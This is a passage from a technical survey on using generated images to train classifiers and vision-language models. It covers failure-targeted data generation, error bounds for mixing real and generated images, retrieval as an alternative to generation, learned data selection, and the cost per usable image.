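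SSIM (structural similarity) compares two images by brightness, contrast and pattern, and is 1 if they are identical. Here it compares each image with a copy shrunk to 336 pixels per side, the CLIP encoder's input size, and enlarged again. This was meant to remove images that lose quality when shrunk. But images full of fur or gravel lose much more than images with plain surfaces and blurred backgrounds, so the score probably favours images with little fine detail. Selection raised the average CLIPScore from 0.34 to 0.36 and the average SSIM from 0.78 to 0.86. With its weight of 0.5, SSIM accounts for about two thirds of the increase in $S$.

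The table shows scores for the version with a 7-billion-parameter language model. The two middle columns show variants that each leave out one step of the method and also use 100,000 examples. The variant without generation presumably uses the web images that came with the captions.

| Test | LLaVA, 558,000 web images | 100,000, not generated | 100,000 generated, no selection | SynthVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
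| ScienceQA | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| MM-Vet | 30.5 | 31.2 | 30.2 | 32.2 |
| VizWiz | 49.9 | 46.8 | 50.2 | 49.3 |
| VQAv2 | 78.7 | 79.3 | 79.1 | 79.4 |
| GQA | 62.5 | 62.9 | 62.2 | 63.1 |
| MMBench | 65.3 | 66.2 | 63.5 | 66.8 |
| POPE | 86.0 | 86.2 | 87.3 | 87.0 |
| MMLU | 36.3 | 39.1 | 40.6 | 41.2 |

SynthVLM did better than LLaVA on every test in the table except VizWiz, which uses photographs taken by blind people. It used 18% as many images as LLaVA in the first stage and 63% as many examples over both stages. Training on the 100,000 examples without generated images was enough to match or beat LLaVA on seven of the eight tests, so most of the reduction in data does not come from generating images, and much of LLaVA's original first-stage data seems to have been unnecessary.

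Generated images gave better results than non-generated ones on all eight tests, by 0.1 to 2.5 points, but only after selection. Without selection, they gave better results on four tests and worse results on four. In the ImageNet experiment described earlier, by contrast, keeping the images with the highest CLIPScores gave worse classifiers than a random choice. A classifier needs training on unusual members of each class, whereas typical images that clearly match their text may be enough for an adapter to learn how the encoder's vectors correspond to words.

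The 4.9-point gain on MMLU is odd, because MMLU is a text-only test and the first stage does not train the language model. Liu and colleagues think it suggests that better-aligned data preserves language ability. The first stage could only affect the score indirectly, through the second stage, so part of the gain may be chance variation between training runs. With a 13-billion-parameter language model, the gain was 2.2 points.

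### Generating images for a model's mistakes

VisionFoundry starts from a list of skills, without looking at which questions the model gets wrong. Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation*, start from the mistakes of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. LLaVA and a stronger model, GPT-4o, answer the training questions of an existing dataset. The pipeline keeps the questions that LLaVA gets wrong and GPT-4o gets right.
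2. GPT-4o describes the image, looks at LLaVA's wrong answer and suggests why LLaVA failed.
3. GPT-4o writes ten new questions that need the same kind of reasoning, each with an answer and an image prompt.
4. FLUX.1-schnell draws ten images for each prompt at different guidance scales, which makes 100 examples per mistake.
5. GPT-4o rates every example from 1 to 3, and only those rated 3 stay in the set.

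The filter removed 29% of the generated-image examples for OK-VQA, whose questions need outside knowledge, and 81% of those for VizWiz. Generators often draw text badly, so for InfoVQA and ScienceQA, which depend on text and diagrams, the researchers kept the original images and had GPT-4o write new questions about them.

For OK-VQA, the pipeline generated 9,009 examples from 607 mistakes. Adding them to LLaVA's usual fine-tuning data, where they made up about 1.4% of the total, raised accuracy from 57.0% to 61.3%. Adding OK-VQA's 9,009 real training questions instead lowered it to 54.3%. LLaVA's usual data already includes these questions, so the real examples were probably repeats. The comparison is therefore between new data and old, and isn't clear evidence that generated images work better than real ones.

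Increasing the number of examples to 124,922 raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, to 61.5%. One possible reason is that the ten images FLUX.1-schnell generated for each prompt look much alike, because it is a distilled generator.

Ben Melech Stan and colleagues also trained on unfiltered examples, which gave 58.8% on OK-VQA. The score with filtering is 61.5% in their results table and 63.3% in their text, so filtering added 2.7 or 4.5 points. Even training on the lowest-rated examples gave 57.5%, slightly more than training with no extra data.

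In another test, they added 10,579 examples aimed at LLaVA's failures to identify objects. Accuracy rose from 39.6% to 96.4% on a two-way question about pets, and from 20.6% to 52.0% on a test of plant and animal species. But on four other recognition tests, accuracy changed by only −0.9 to +5.4 points. The initial 39.6% on the pet question is worse than guessing, so as with MiMo, much of the gain may come from learning how to answer.

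### Is it the targeting that helps?

The OK-VQA researchers did not run the same pipeline without targeting the model's mistakes, so it is unclear whether that step matters. *Failure-Informed Image Self-Augmentation for Multimodal Large Language Model Self-Improvement* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison. Its method, FISA, uses no stronger model. The model being trained captions a real image, identifies the words that determine the answer, and rewrites the rest of the caption to make the question harder, for example by adding a similar object nearby. Z-Image-Turbo then generates an image from the new caption.

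The untargeted alternative generates new images from plain captions of the same photographs. Both methods start from 3,000 real questions and add the same number of images. The scores are averages over six tests.

| Model | Real questions only | Plus untargeted images | Plus images aimed at failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 69.3 | 70.0 | 70.5 |
| Gemma3-4B | 70.0 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.0 | 57.6 | 58.4 |

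Targeting raised scores by 0.5 to 1.0 points. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a similar-sized effect in *R1-SyntheticVL*. They had four models write and solve new problems, then steered later problems towards the kind that only some of the models could solve. This steering raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on MathVista from 74.6% to 75.6%.

The gains may be small partly because choosing images that a model gets wrong raises the share of generator errors. The model often fails because the image itself is wrong. Suppose 22% of generated images are wrong, and the model misses the stored answer for 80% of those and for 30% of the correct ones. Then 43% of the chosen images are wrong.

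FISA uses two checks to limit this. The model must answer the question correctly from the rewritten caption alone, and it must answer correctly from the image at least once in 16 random attempts, even though its most likely answer is wrong. A model that guessed among four options would pass the second check 99% of the time, so the check removes only images about which the model is consistently wrong. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, about half of the images that passed the caption check still showed what the answer required. Adding the second check raised this to just over 65%. Jiang and colleagues found that a CLIPScore filter improved LLaVA by about 5 points and the other two models hardly at all.

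Roughly a third of FISA's training images may contradict their answers, but the models still improved. They train on the 3,000 real questions at the same time, which probably limits the harm from the mismatched images.

### Why Qwen-Image can be poor for classifiers and useful for assistants

A classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures reached 9.9% accuracy on real photographs, the worst result among the thirteen generators that Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested. VisionFoundry's images from Qwen-Image-2512, however, improved a vision-language model on all five perception tests. The results aren't directly comparable, because the classifier was trained from scratch and the vision-language model already scored 66.0% on CV-Bench-3D before fine-tuning. The newer version of the generator probably doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen-Image-2512 was one of the three generators whose images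 sharply lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the test by Khan and colleagues.

Previous training on photographs can be only part of the explanation. In the detection and segmentation tests by Adamkiewicz and colleagues, the networks started from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet photographs, yet training on Qwen-Image's pictures still gave less than a fifth of the scores that training on real ones did. The amount of training may matter as much. The detector made 26 passes over its images in batches of 16, or about 160,000 updates, while VisionFoundry's models made 78 updates and changed their vision encoders especially slowly. Short, gentle training leaves most of what a model learned from photographs in place.

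The prompts also differ. The classifier's images came from bare class names, and the same generator did much better with detailed captions. VisionFoundry's long, varied prompts likewise leave a generator less room to repeat its most common composition.

The third difference is what the model has to learn from the picture. Telling a Labrador from a golden retriever depends on fur, while telling which of two objects is nearer depends on layout. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through the VAEs of three generators, without generating anything, and trained classifiers on the output. Accuracy on untouched photographs fell by only 2.4 to 3.3 points, from 73.0%. It fell by about 14 points, from 51.6%, when the classifiers received only the fine detail, but by only 1.1 to 1.7 points when they received only the coarse structure. Questions about depth or direction rely mostly on the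 coarse structure, which the generators' VAEs preserved well.

No study has varied these three factors one at a time with the same generator. A useful test would be to fine-tune an assistant on images that Qwen-Image generates from object names alone, or on questions that depend on texture, and check whether the gains disappear.

In *ViPER* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model captions a photograph, the original Qwen-Image redraws the scene from the caption, and the vision-language model compares the two pictures to find mistakes in its caption. It then trains on the photograph, the caption and the corrections. This exercise and a second one, which uses images from another generator, together raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average score on seven tests by 1.7 points. The model doesn't train on Qwen-Image's pictures directly, so their texture and repetitiveness matter little,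 and the gain isn't further evidence for using them as training images.

A better generator helps when the answer depends on an accurate drawing. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated mathematics and science problems, whose images include geometric figures and circuit diagrams. Its MathVista score fell from 68.2% to 66.3% with images from Stable Diffusion and to 67.9% with Nano Banana, but rose to 70.8% with the newer Nano Banana Pro. By contrast, newer generators usually gave worse results for classifiers trained on images from short prompts. A triangle that doesn't close or an angle in the wrong place makes the stored answer to a geometry problem false, and variety between images can't compensate for that.

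## Mixing real and generated images

Most people who train on generated images also have some real ones and must decide how many generated images to add. A model trained on few images learns chance patterns in them, and extra images reduce that error. But generated images also bias the model towards the generator's distribution, and adding more of them does not remove this bias.

### A bound on the error of a mixture

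*Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (Kua and Song, 2026) combines both errors in one formula for a dataset of $n$ real images with $\alpha$ generated images added for each. The formula uses the total variation distance $d(p,q)$ between the real distribution $p$ and the generated distribution $q$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of images. If 10% of real retriever photographs show snow and no generated ones do, $d$ is at least 0.1.

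The formula limits the excess risk, which is how much worse a trained classifier $\hat f_\alpha$ does on real images than the best classifier of its type, $f^*$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, up to constant factors and with $c=\log(1/\delta)$,

$$\begin{aligned}R_p(\hat f_\alpha)-R_p(f^*)\;\lesssim\;&\frac{2\alpha}{1+\alpha}M\,d(p,q)+M\sqrt{\frac{c}{(1+\alpha)n}}\\&+\beta\,\frac{\sqrt{\alpha n c}+c\,[\log n+\alpha\log(\alpha n)]}{1+\alpha}+\frac{c\,M\,T\log n}{1+\alpha}+\hat R(\hat f_\alpha).\end{aligned}$$

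- The shift term comes first, with $M$ for the largest possible loss. It is zero without generated images and grows towards $2M\,d(p,q)$ as they take over.
- The sample-size term, with the square root over $(1+\alpha)n$, shrinks as the training set grows.
- The terms with $\beta$ measure stability, meaning how much the classifier's loss can change when one training image changes.
- The term with $T$ measures how much the generated images depend on any single real one. It vanishes if the generator never saw the real images.
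- $\hat R(\hat f_\alpha)$ is the classifier's error on its own training set.

A share $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ of the training images is generated, so any classifier's average loss on the mixture differs from its loss on real images by at most that share times $M\,d(p,q)$. The shift term counts this difference twice, because the trained classifier's loss may be lower on the mixture than on real images, while the best classifier's may be higher.

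The bound is loose. With 45,000 photographs the sample-size term is about $1/\sqrt{45{,}000}=0.005$, so adding generated images can lower it by less than that. The smallest shift Kua and Song detected on CIFAR-10 was 0.03, which would raise the first term by far more, yet three of their four classifiers improved. They therefore use the bound to explain trends, not to predict accuracy.

Adding generated images can lower a classifier's risk by at most the excess risk it had when trained on real images alone, because no classifier can have lower risk than the best one of its type. A classifier that is already close to the best so has little to gain.

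### Testing the bound

Kua and Song trained four kinds of classifier from scratch on six datasets of small images, two of them medical. The generators were not T2I models and learned only from the classifier's training images. This avoids the main confounder in studies with Stable Diffusion, where a gain may come from the millions of other images that the generator learned from.

A classifier's error rates on real test images and on generated images can differ by at most $d(p,q)$, which nobody can compute for images. The largest gap among 36 classifiers is therefore a lower bound on the shift. On CIFAR-100 this gap was 0.70 for a VAE used as a generator, whose images are blurry, and 0.08 for a diffusion model called VP-SDE. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-100's real test images. The middle three columns are for training sets with one extra image per photograph.

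| Classifier | Photographs only | Plus VAE images | Plus diffusion images | Plus transformed photographs | Plus eight diffusion images per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 51.4 | 46.6 | 66.4 |
| Swin-T | 58.7 | 58.6 | 64.5 | 61.4 | 71.7 |
| ViT | 58.7 | 59.0 | 63.1 | 61.3 | 72.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 76.7 | 72.6 | 75.9 | 76.9 | 76.3 |

On five of the six datasets, generators with a larger detected shift tended to help less. Part of that relation may be an artefact, because the same test errors enter both the shift estimate and the gain. The most accurate classifier gained least on the two CIFAR datasets, as expected from the limit. On DermaMNIST, which contains skin-lesion pictures, the most accurate classifier, ResNet-18, gained most, rising from 78.4% to 82.8% with eight diffusion images per photograph.

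The 24-point gain in the table's top row may be partly due to extra training, because Kua and Song trained every classifier for a fixed number of passes. Adding eight images per photograph meant nine times as many updates, and a network that starts at 41.9% accuracy probably needed more training of any kind. To control for this, they also trained the classifiers on randomly distorted, cropped and flipped copies of the photographs, with the same number of extra images and updates. Where the gains from generated images were largest, these copies produced most of the improvement. With one extra image per photograph, they produced roughly half the gain on CIFAR-100. On DermaMNIST, eight copies per photograph raised the accuracy of all four classifiers, while images from another diffusion model lowered it for all four.

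Scarce data also makes the generator worse. When Kua and Song kept only a fifth of CIFAR-100, the shift they detected for the VP-SDE model rose from 0.08 to 0.31. So the people who could gain the most from extra images have the worst generators, unless they use one someone else trained.

### How many generated images equal one real image

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, compared the two kinds of generator directly. A closed-set generator learns only from the classifier's own photographs, and an open-set generator is a pretrained T2I model. They started with $n$ photographs, added either more photographs or generated images, and looked for the amounts that gave equal accuracy. To the results they fitted

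$$\frac{n_{\text{gen}}}{n}\approx c_1^{\,\tau n}\Big(c_2^{\,n_{\text{real}}/n}-1\Big),$$

where $n_{\text{gen}}$ generated images are worth $n_{\text{real}}$ extra photographs and $\tau$ is a constant for each dataset. For CIFAR-10 with a closed-set generator, $c_1=0.88$, $c_2=2.53$ and $\tau=1/5{,}000$. Because $c_2$ exceeds 1, each further photograph costs more generated images than the one before.

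The formula predicts the measured results poorly. For someone with 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs who wants the benefit of 25,000 more, it gives 0.8 generated images per extra photograph. The measured accuracies give about two, because the extra photographs brought the classifier to 93.4%, and matching that took about 50,000 generated images. The exchange rates below come from the measured accuracies, interpolated where they fall between two runs. Each is the number of generated images per extra photograph needed to match the effect of doubling the real set.

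| Dataset | Photographs at the start | Accuracy before and after doubling (%) | Closed-set generator | Pretrained T2I generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 33.2 → 40.8 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 74.2 → 83.6 | 2 | over 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25,000 | 89.9 → 93.4 | 2 | over 2 |
| ImageNet-100 | 6,500 | 26.1 → 43.2 | over 10 | 1.4 |
| ImageNet-100 | 26,000 | 62.8 → 75.5 | over 5 | 2 to 3 |
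| BloodMNIST | 1,200 | 91.8 → 94.6 | 2 | – |
| BloodMNIST | 6,000 | 97.1 → 97.8 | 1.6 | – |

ImageNet-100 has 100 of ImageNet's classes, and BloodMNIST shows blood cells under a microscope. The text-to-image generator was Stable Diffusion 1.4 for CIFAR-10 and Stable Diffusion 3, with varied captions, for ImageNet-100. A generator trained on simple, centred pictures can imitate them well, but 6,500 photographs of 100 classes are far too few to train one. Stable Diffusion 3 produced much better images of those classes. It was useless for blood cells because it could barely link the names of cell types to what they look like.

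Images from text-to-image generators become poorer substitutes for additional photographs as the training set gains photographs. Adding 26,000 photographs to an initial 6,500 from ImageNet-100 raises accuracy to 67.4%, while adding 65,000 Stable Diffusion 3 images instead raises it to only 64.8%. With the full 130,000 photographs, another 130,000 generated images add 1.5 points. Gains from a closed-set generator on this dataset fade quickly as more images are added, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to repetition. On a measure of how widely images of one class spread out in a network's features, real ImageNet-100 photographs scored 2.09 and closed-set images 1.17.

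Adding eight generated images per CIFAR-10 photograph did not improve Kua and Song's ResNet-18, but adding five raised the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' ResNet-110 from 93.4% to 96.4%. The ResNet-110 had more room to improve because it started from a lower accuracy, and Wang and colleagues' generator was probably better. They also trained for a fixed number of passes over the data, so adding images lengthened training, which may account for some of the three-point gain.

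Real images also make the quality of the generated ones matter less. In another test, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on 13,000 generated images of ten animals, made either by Stable Diffusion 2 with one plain prompt or by Stable Diffusion 3 with varied captions. Accuracy was 59.9% with the first set and 71.9% with the second. Adding 1,300 photographs raised it to 81.5% and 82.8%, and adding 13,000 raised it to 94.1% for both.

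All these tests add images to a set. Replacing photographs at a fixed total doesn't increase the sample size, so if the photographs come from the test distribution, replacement should only do harm. In *Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs* (2025), which trains a detector of air bubbles in pipettes on 2,240 images, accuracy hardly changed when up to a quarter of the images were generated, but fell markedly when all of them were. Replacement helped in *SynGallery* (2026), which trains models to recognise museum paintings. There the real training images were studio photographs from a catalogue, which were unlike the test images. Replacing all 12,403 with gallery scenes rendered from the catalogue, seen from several angles, raised the score from 67.2 to 73.5 on a test without distractors, which are images that match none of the works. With distractors, a model trained on the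 full set of 24,490 rendered scenes scored 34.4, against 36.0 for one trained on 397,000 real images.

### Where real images are very scarce

Medical and industrial users have the most to gain from generated images, but a test on pictures of injuries was discouraging. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (Zhang, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) tried to recognise five kinds of trauma using 362 pictures of 211 actors and dummies made up to look injured. Each method enlarged the training set to 2,000 images per class. The baseline was AugMix, which blends several randomly distorted copies of the same photograph and needs no generator.

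The table shows the change in recall, averaged over classes and in percentage points, relative to AugMix when a ResNet-50 was trained on each enlarged set. The last column averages the five tasks.

| Source of the extra images | Severe bleeding | Head | Torso | Arms | Legs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter, drawing from a photograph's features | +2.1 | +32.6 | +6.8 | −3.6 | −4.2 | +6.7 |
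| Img2Img, noising and redrawing a photograph | −9.0 | +8.0 | +7.8 | −9.7 | +21.8 | +3.8 |
| Img2Img with DreamBooth | +1.2 | +9.3 | +8.9 | −0.9 | +2.7 | +4.2 |
| DreamBooth, which teaches the generator a new word for the injury | −8.2 | +0.1 | −2.8 | −2.6 | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| StyleGAN2 trained on the photographs | −7.0 | +2.5 | +8.6 | −20.5 | +5.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuned Stable Diffusion | −4.6 | +0.1 | −4.6 | −5.1 | −9.5 | −4.7 |
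| OpenAI's gpt-image-1.5, from prompts only | −15.2 | −7.9 | −23.1 | −26.9 | +4.7 | −13.7 |

As Zhang and colleagues conclude, no method beat AugMix on all five tasks. However, the three methods that start from a real photograph beat it on average, and the evidence is too limited to dismiss that advantage. The test images show only about 60 subjects, so a few images can change a score by several points. The results also depend on the classifier. In the main experiment, which trained a small network on features from a frozen DINOv2 model, the gpt-image-1.5 images gave the best result of any method for severe bleeding, at 82.5%.

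Zhang and colleagues then compared each method's gain with its distance from the real images, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a similarity function $k$, real images $x,x'$ and generated images $y,y'$,

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb E[k(x,x')]+\mathbb E[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(x,y)],$$

which is zero when the two sets are as similar to each other as they are within themselves. Methods with a lower MMD generally gained more, and the methods that start from a photograph had the lowest. MMD doesn't measure whether the images add anything new, since near-copies of the training photographs would also score well.

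The generated images were also too easy to classify. Zhang and colleagues picked about 50 of the best images from each method, and classifiers trained on AugMix data had 11% to 45% higher recall on them than on comparable real images. Wounds in the generated images were clean, well lit and shown from a good angle. Adding more generated images didn't reliably help, since the best ratio of generated to real images was 1 for IP-Adapter, 2 for gpt-image-1.5 and 5 for Img2Img.

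A second test used photographs of welds, with 500 real images per class. AugMix scored 80.5%, and the five generative methods scored between 75.4% and 77.8%. Both datasets show things that are rare in generators' training data, and Zhang and colleagues did not tune each method, so the result applies to such subjects and to methods used without individual tuning.

### Retrieving real images instead

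For common subjects, a web dataset usually contains unused real images. Geng and colleagues made the most careful comparison of using these images with generating new ones, across five recognition tasks: ImageNet, textures, aircraft types, car models and flowers.

For the generated sets, a language model wrote captions around each class name, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated images from them at guidance scale 2. For the retrieved sets, the researchers searched the two billion image-text pairs of LAION-2B. Aircraft and flowers have distinctive names, so for those tasks they took every image whose caption contained a class name. For the other tasks, they took images when either the image or its caption was among the closest to the class name in CLIP's vector space. In both kinds of set, they kept the 30% of images in each class with the highest CLIPScore. They then fine-tuned a CLIP model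 already trained on LAION-2B.

The largest difference was on aircraft, where, as described earlier, accuracy was 82.7% with 139,000 retrieved images and 68.7% with as many generated ones. Adding generated images narrowed this gap slowly, and it took 500,000 of them to match 15,000 retrieved images, or about 33 to 1. On textures, zero-shot accuracy rose from 56.3% to 59.6% with 110,000 generated images, then declined with more. On ImageNet, cars and flowers, enlarging the generated set steadily lowered zero-shot accuracy.

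An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing and two sets of wheels at the rear, but Geng and colleagues found that generated images of it often had the wrong number of either. Such an image still looks like an aircraft, but it is mislabelled for a task where the engines decide the label. The scores are consistent with these errors lowering zero-shot accuracy. Models trained on 15,000 retrieved images and on 500,000 generated images both reached about 72% in linear probing, so their features were equally useful, but zero-shot accuracy was 39.5% with the retrieved images and 28.9% with the generated ones.

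The researchers also separated the generator's texture from its mistakes about content. They added noise to the retrieved photographs and let Stable Diffusion remove it, which keeps the scene but gives it the generator's fine detail. More noise leaves less of the original. Any amount of noise lowered accuracy on aircraft, but on ImageNet, where broad shapes are enough, accuracy barely fell until the noise reached half strength. Even then, the treated photographs were clearly better training data than images generated from captions, so texture explains only part of the gap and content explains much of the rest.

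CLIPScore did not show any of this, and rated the generated sets as high as the retrieved ones or higher. Three generated flute images that no person would accept scored between 0.263 and 0.285, while a retrieved flute image needed only 0.249 to be in the top 30%. Filtering both sources by CLIPScore will therefore make the generated images look better.

Adding generated images to the 139,000 retrieved aircraft images gave lower accuracy than training on the retrieved images alone. The result also held with two earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, with prompts taken from captions of real images, and after removing retrieved images that resembled the benchmarks' training sets.

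### What a generator can still add

The data processing inequality, the theorem behind the retrieval argument, doesn't determine which of two small training sets improves a model more. The CLIP model in Geng and colleagues' experiment had already been trained on LAION-2B, but further training on 139,000 images from the same dataset still raised its accuracy by 17.8 points because it focused the model on aircraft. Generated images can focus training in the same way, and a generator can keep producing them, whereas the search of two billion captions found only those 139,000 suitable aircraft images.

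Retrieval also can't supply a picture that doesn't exist, and it is impossible with newer generators because their developers have not released the training images. Geng and colleagues could therefore run their test only on Stable Diffusion, and nobody can repeat the same test on Qwen-Image or FLUX.

Some later evidence is more favorable to generated images, though it doesn't involve retrieval. Ben Melech Stan and colleagues took questions written to address LLaVA's mistakes on VizWiz photographs, paired them with either real VizWiz pictures or generated ones, and added the examples to LLaVA's usual training data. The two versions scored about the same, with the generated one ahead on TextVQA, OK-VQA and MMBench. VisionFoundry's half-and-half mixture with LLaVA data also performed well. In both cases, most of the value came from new questions and answers, which a retrieved photograph doesn't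 supply.

Generated images help most where there are no real ones. Wang and colleagues trained an image encoder on photographs of 50 ImageNet classes and tested it on 50 others by matching images to class names. Its score rose from 8.9% to 39.2% when they added Stable Diffusion 3 images of the missing classes to the training set, one for every real image.

### Weighting and separate normalisation

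Training can give generated images less weight than photographs. Multiplying the loss on each generated image by a factor $\lambda < 1$ makes $\alpha$ generated images per photograph influence the model about as much as $\lambda\alpha$ unweighted ones. In the bound, this reduces both the shift term and the gain from sample size.

Importance weighting gives each generated image its own factor, $w(x)=p(x)/q(x)$. The average loss under the generator's distribution then equals the average under the real one:

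$$\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\Big[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\Big]=\mathbb E_{x\sim p}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

In the earlier truck example, 5.3% of the filtered images showed the view from above, instead of the intended 10%. Weighting those 400 images by 1.9 and the 7,200 side views by 0.95 brings their share to 10%. Like filtering, weighting can't add a view that the generator never produces.

Nobody knows $p(x)/q(x)$ for an image. The usual estimate uses a classifier trained to distinguish real images from generated ones, and the weight is the ratio of its probabilities for real and generated. These classifiers are almost always right (Wang and colleagues' exceeded 98% accuracy on CIFAR-10), often because they detect texture that is irrelevant to the downstream task. Nearly every generated image would therefore get a weight near zero.

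Separate normalisation deals with a simpler difference, in the average and spread of a network's internal values. Many image networks, including ResNet, contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract the batch's average from each internal value and divide by the batch's spread. Suppose one such value averages 0 for photographs and 2 for generated images. In a half-and-half batch the average is 1, so after normalisation photographs fall below zero on average and generated images above it, and the later layers have to handle two different ranges. With a separate average and spread for each source, both are centred on zero, and testing on photographs uses only the photographs' figures. This can't correct a wrong engine or a missing view. It also doesn't help networks that normalise each image on its own, such as the vision transformers used in many CLIP models and assistants.

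### Why learned selection is hard

Instead of estimating weights by a rule, a small network can learn them from their effect on real images. Du, Zhao and Li (2026), in *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection*, analyse this approach, which often does no better than using every image. One round goes as follows:

1. The selection network gives each of the $N$ training images in a batch a weight $w_i$.
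2. The classifier takes a trial step on the weighted loss.
3. The method measures the loss after that step on a batch of real validation images from the target distribution.
4. It changes the selection network so that the validation loss would have been lower, and the classifier then takes its real step with the new weights.

If the weights were free to move by themselves, each would change by

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i+\frac{\eta}{S}\,(a_i-\bar a),\qquad a_i=\bar\gamma^{\top}g_i.$$

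Here $g_i$ is the gradient of training image $i$, $\bar\gamma$ is the combined gradient of the validation images, $S$ is the sum of the weights, $\eta$ is a step size and $\bar a$ is the weighted average of the $a_i$. An image gains weight if training on it helps on real images more than the current weighted average. FROST, the method described earlier that drops unhelpful images, compares gradients in the same way.

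The problem is that helpful images raise the average $\bar a$ as they gain weight, so other images fall below it and lose weight. Du and colleagues prove that in a simplified setting with fixed $a_i$, a single image ends up with all the weight. In practice, one image out of 64 or 256 took 5% to 25% of the weight. If one image in 64 holds 25% and the rest share the remainder equally, the batch is equivalent to only about 14 equally weighted images. The selection network's updates then depend heavily on which image happened to get the most weight. Du and colleagues found that the signal-to-noise ratio of these updates was about a tenth of the ratio for the classifier's updates.

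They propose larger batches, which spread the weight, and more informative inputs for the selection network. These include how close an image lies to its nearest real neighbours and to the centre of its class, how often another classifier forgot it during training, and whether it is real or generated. They tested this on four benchmarks whose training images differ from the test images, such as one with birds on unusual backgrounds. They used about as many generated images as real ones. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

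| Selection method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 68.3 |
| CLIPScore threshold | 68.3 |
| Importance weighting | 67.4 |
| Filter classifier trained on the training images | 62.9 |
| Filter classifier trained on the real validation images | 70.9 |
| MetaWeightNet, an earlier learned method | 68.8 |
| Learned selection, batches of 64 | 71.0 |
| Learned selection, batches of 1,024 | 73.8 |
| Learned selection, batches of 1,024, but the selection network receives only the raw image | 68.2 |

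Large batches helped only when the inputs were informative. The comparison is somewhat biased toward selection, because the two best methods use real validation images from the target distribution. No baseline adds those images to the training set, the obvious first thing to try. Learned selection still gained 3.7 points over no selection on three of the benchmarks with only five validation images per class.

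## What a usable image costs

A rejected image costs as much to make as a kept one, so the price of a usable image depends on the rejection rate as well as the price list. Let $c_p$, $c_g$ and $c_v$ be the cost of writing one prompt, generating one image and checking it. Let $A$ be the cost of a human audit and $N$ the number of usable images. Then each usable image costs

$$C=\frac{c_p+c_g+c_v}{s}+\frac{A}{N},\qquad s=(1-e)(1-FR),$$

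where $s$ is the share of generated images that are both correct and kept. As before, $e$ is the generator's error rate and $FR$ is the share of correct images that the verifier discards.

In VisionFoundry's audited run, 99 of 140 attempts were both correct and kept, so each usable image took 1.41 attempts on average. If only the rejection rate $r$ is known, the number of images generated per image kept, $1/(1-r)$, can serve as an estimate. This gives 1.4 for VisionFoundry, which rejected 28.6% of its images, and 3.3 for Fine-T2I, which rejected 70%. Fine-T2I actually generated between 3.4 and 10 images per image kept, because its pipeline picked the best of one to three candidates before filtering.

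The cost of each kept image rises faster as the rejection rate increases. Raising the rate from 20% to 30% adds 14% to that cost, and raising it from 70% to 80% adds 50%.

### Prices in late 2026

Blanco (2026), in *Nano Banana 2.1 de Google*, reports that Google charges 3.36 cents for an image about 1,024 pixels wide from the newest version of its Nano Banana generator, about half the price of the previous version. Loupia (2026), in *Google lance Nano Banana 2.1*, also reports that Google halved the price for developers.

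OpenAI charges by the token, so the cost of an image depends on its size and level of detail. TrustList's *GPT Image 2.6 Flare* (2026) lists $30 per million image output tokens, and its *GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst* (2026) lists the same rate for the more detailed model. GPT Images 2.5 also had this rate in September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI GPT Images 2.5 delivers higher quality* (2026). The token counts in the table are assumptions.

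The main cost of an open generator is computing time. Bhat and colleagues measured 1.59 seconds for FLUX.1-dev. The table assumes a rented graphics processor at $3 an hour that is never idle.

| Generator | Price per image | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 3.36 cents | 6 October 2026 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 6.7 cents | 6 October 2026 |
| GPT Image 2.6, 1,000 output tokens (assumed) | 3 cents | 4 November 2026 |
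| GPT Image 2.6, 4,000 output tokens (assumed) | 12 cents | 4 November 2026 |
| FLUX.1-dev, $3 an hour (assumed) | 0.13 cents | 2026 |

Closed generators also take time. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) says that Flare needs as little as six seconds per image at low quality. At that speed, the 14,000 or so attempts behind a set like VisionFoundry's would take about 23 hours if made one after another, though a developer can run many requests at once.

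According to Ma and colleagues, a high-quality stock photograph often costs more than $10, and its licence usually forbids sharing it. Photographs retrieved from the web cost far less, and Geng and colleagues found that they often make better training images than generated ones for common subjects.

### When the check costs more than the image

A vision-language model that checks an image takes the image, the statement and its instructions as input and outputs a verdict. Judges that reason before answering output many more tokens, and Google bills this reasoning as output, which costs more per token than input (*Gemini Developer API pricing*).

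The table is based on assumed counts of 1,500 input tokens per check, with 10 output tokens for a bare yes or no and 2,000 for a verdict after reasoning. The Flash-Lite price comes from ChangeRadar's *Google Gemini*, a price tracker, and the other prices come from Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing*.

| Judge | Price per million tokens, input / output | Bare verdict | Verdict after reasoning | As of |
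|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 / $1.50 | 0.04 cents | 0.34 cents | 26 August 2026 |
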